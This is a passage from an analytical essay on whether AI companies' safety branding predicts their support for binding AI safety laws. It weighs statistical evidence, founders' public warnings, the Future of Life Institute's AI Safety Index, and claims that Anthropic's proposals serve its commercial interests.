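Researchers commonly take a pattern seriously only if the probability of it arising by chance is below 1 in 20. With six companies and one success, that probability cannot fall below 1 in 6, however well the theory fits.

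The missing scores weaken the test further. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have scores on federal duties for both 2023 and 2026. With three companies, the chance of a match by luck is 1 in 3 under the narrow definition and 2 in 3 under the broad one. Google may also have kept its support, since its position in 2025 is unknown. If two of the six companies were consistent, Anthropic would be one of them by luck 1 time in 3. Under the broad definition, at least one of the two branded companies would match by luck 3 times in 5, since the chance that both miss is 4/6 × 3/5, or 2 in 5.

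The narrow definition also leaves out OpenAI, which an observer in 2023 would have counted as safety-branded after reading the companies' founding documents. Excluding it because of what it did in 2025 means choosing the definition to suit the result. The broad definition is the fairer test, and under it branding was a poor predictor. Of the two branded companies, one kept its support for binding duties, and the other had the largest fall on the two federal questions, from 4 points in 2023 to none in 2025.

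Safety branding does better at predicting where companies ended up. In 2026, the two safety-branded companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are the only ones that score 2 on federal duties. Two companies picked at random from the six would match that pair 1 time in 15. But only three of the six have a score for that year, and among those three the chance is 1 in 3. Switching the test from consistency to support after seeing the scores also unfairly favors the theory.

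### Founders who warn about AI

Elon Musk is the hardest case for any definition of safety branding. He called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. In September 2023 he told senators there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and in 2024 he put the chance of it going bad at 10% to 20%. He gave jurors a similar warning in 2026 during his lawsuit against Altman. Two of xAI's other co-founders signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

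Musk also backed SB 1047 personally. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he was among the executives who responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026.

Despite Musk's warnings about AI, the index lists no public position from xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law or preemption. Its recommendations for the company begin with the statement that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI never promised to campaign for safety laws, so its silence is not inconsistent. But anyone who had used Musk's warnings to predict that it would campaign for them would have been wrong.

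Google's leaders are similarly divided. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, signed the extinction statement, and Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated. Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, told the Paris summit in February 2025, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Google's requests to the White House the following month were closer to Pichai's view. Altman also signed the extinction statement, two years before he opposed prior approval.

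A leader's warnings are therefore a poor guide to their company's position on a bill. The warnings may still be sincere, since someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and also that a particular regulator would make things worse, or that a rival would be more careless.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed published comparison of the companies is the index itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, produces it twice a year. The July 2026 edition covered nine developers, including five of the six here but not Microsoft. It worked like this:

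1. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire. The indicators fall into six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.
2. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They judged against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved.
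3. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

| Developer | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the same order on the index as they do on support in 2026. This only weakly confirms that order, because the index mostly measures other things. Policy conduct is one of ten indicators under information sharing, which is one of six categories, so with equal weights it would make up 1/60 of the overall score. It has no published grade of its own.

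The evidence that the experts read is more useful than the grades. It records each company's positions on the EU's AI Act, four state bills and preemption, along with its testimony, consultation replies and trade group memberships. Some entries are generous. OpenAI is listed as having "No public stance" on SB 53, although the same page quotes its letter asking Newsom to accept compliance with other frameworks instead. An entry on Anthropic is a little harsh, because the preference for federal rules in the company's endorsement of SB 53 is described as a departure from its earlier approach, when Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard three months before.

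The institute concluded that the commercial conduct and legislative positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their leaders' reassuring words. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. But the institute's staff stopped collecting evidence on the day OpenAI published its plan for compulsory federal testing, and more than four months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked. With a later cutoff, the institute's index might have been more favorable to OpenAI and less favorable to Anthropic.

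There are also reasons to expect the institute to favour companies that share its opinions. It grades companies partly on whether they endorsed its own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts, founded Encode, whose employee Nathan Calvin has spent two years criticizing OpenAI's lobbying. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much her opinion mattered.

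Anthropic has a weaker record on its voluntary promises. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

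A company can relax its own pledge while asking for a law without being hypocritical, because a developer that pauses alone loses its position and may barely slow the field, whereas a law would bind its rivals too. But the three questions in the scoring table cover only law, and how a company treats its own promises is at least as relevant to its safety brand. On that measure, Anthropic was no more consistent than the others.

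### Whether safety is good for Anthropic's business

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. A few days later, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) made both accusations at length. Its argument has three parts:

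1. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Describing catastrophic risks, and its own ability to manage them, reassured investors.
2. Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so compulsory testing would add little to its costs.
3. Start-ups, universities and open-source developers would have to pay for these things from scratch. Regulation would turn Anthropic's past spending into an advantage over them.

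The second part is plausible, and it also applies to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. The third is weaker. Anthropic's framework covers only companies above its revenue or spending threshold, which excludes nearly every start-up and university. The Next Web expected it to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, all of which can afford testing. A growing firm about to cross the threshold would have more reason to complain.

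Karpf raises a better objection. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and had just had two profitable quarters. If all the companies slow down together, the leader is likely to stay ahead. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but did not think the industry should police itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says the aim is to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains one way this works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. On this account, a safety brand is meant to be profitable, because competitors would not copy it otherwise.

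Anthropic's gains from its safety proposals don't show that it is insincere. The Fudan article itself says that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other". Amodei concedes that although his plan works best if Anthropic leads the industry, leading also speeds the industry up.

Cases where a firm's interests conflict with its stated beliefs are more informative. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Its opposition to the 2025 moratorium lost it goodwill at the White House, and the Massachusetts evaluations would probably have cost it money. The leaked draft bill suggests the opposite, because it would have made it harder for the government to use its power over companies like Anthropic. To Hashim, it looked like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Mowshowitz, who has criticized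 the company from the same side, thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

By late November Amodei had moved away from the draft. He wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and mostly approves of them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei added that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In a post of 7 December he went further, promising that Anthropic would follow through on the measures it had said it would support and that this would soon be clear. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the post in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). If the company circulates another bill that overrides state laws in exchange for less than it asked for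 in June, its score of 2 on state laws will be hard to defend.
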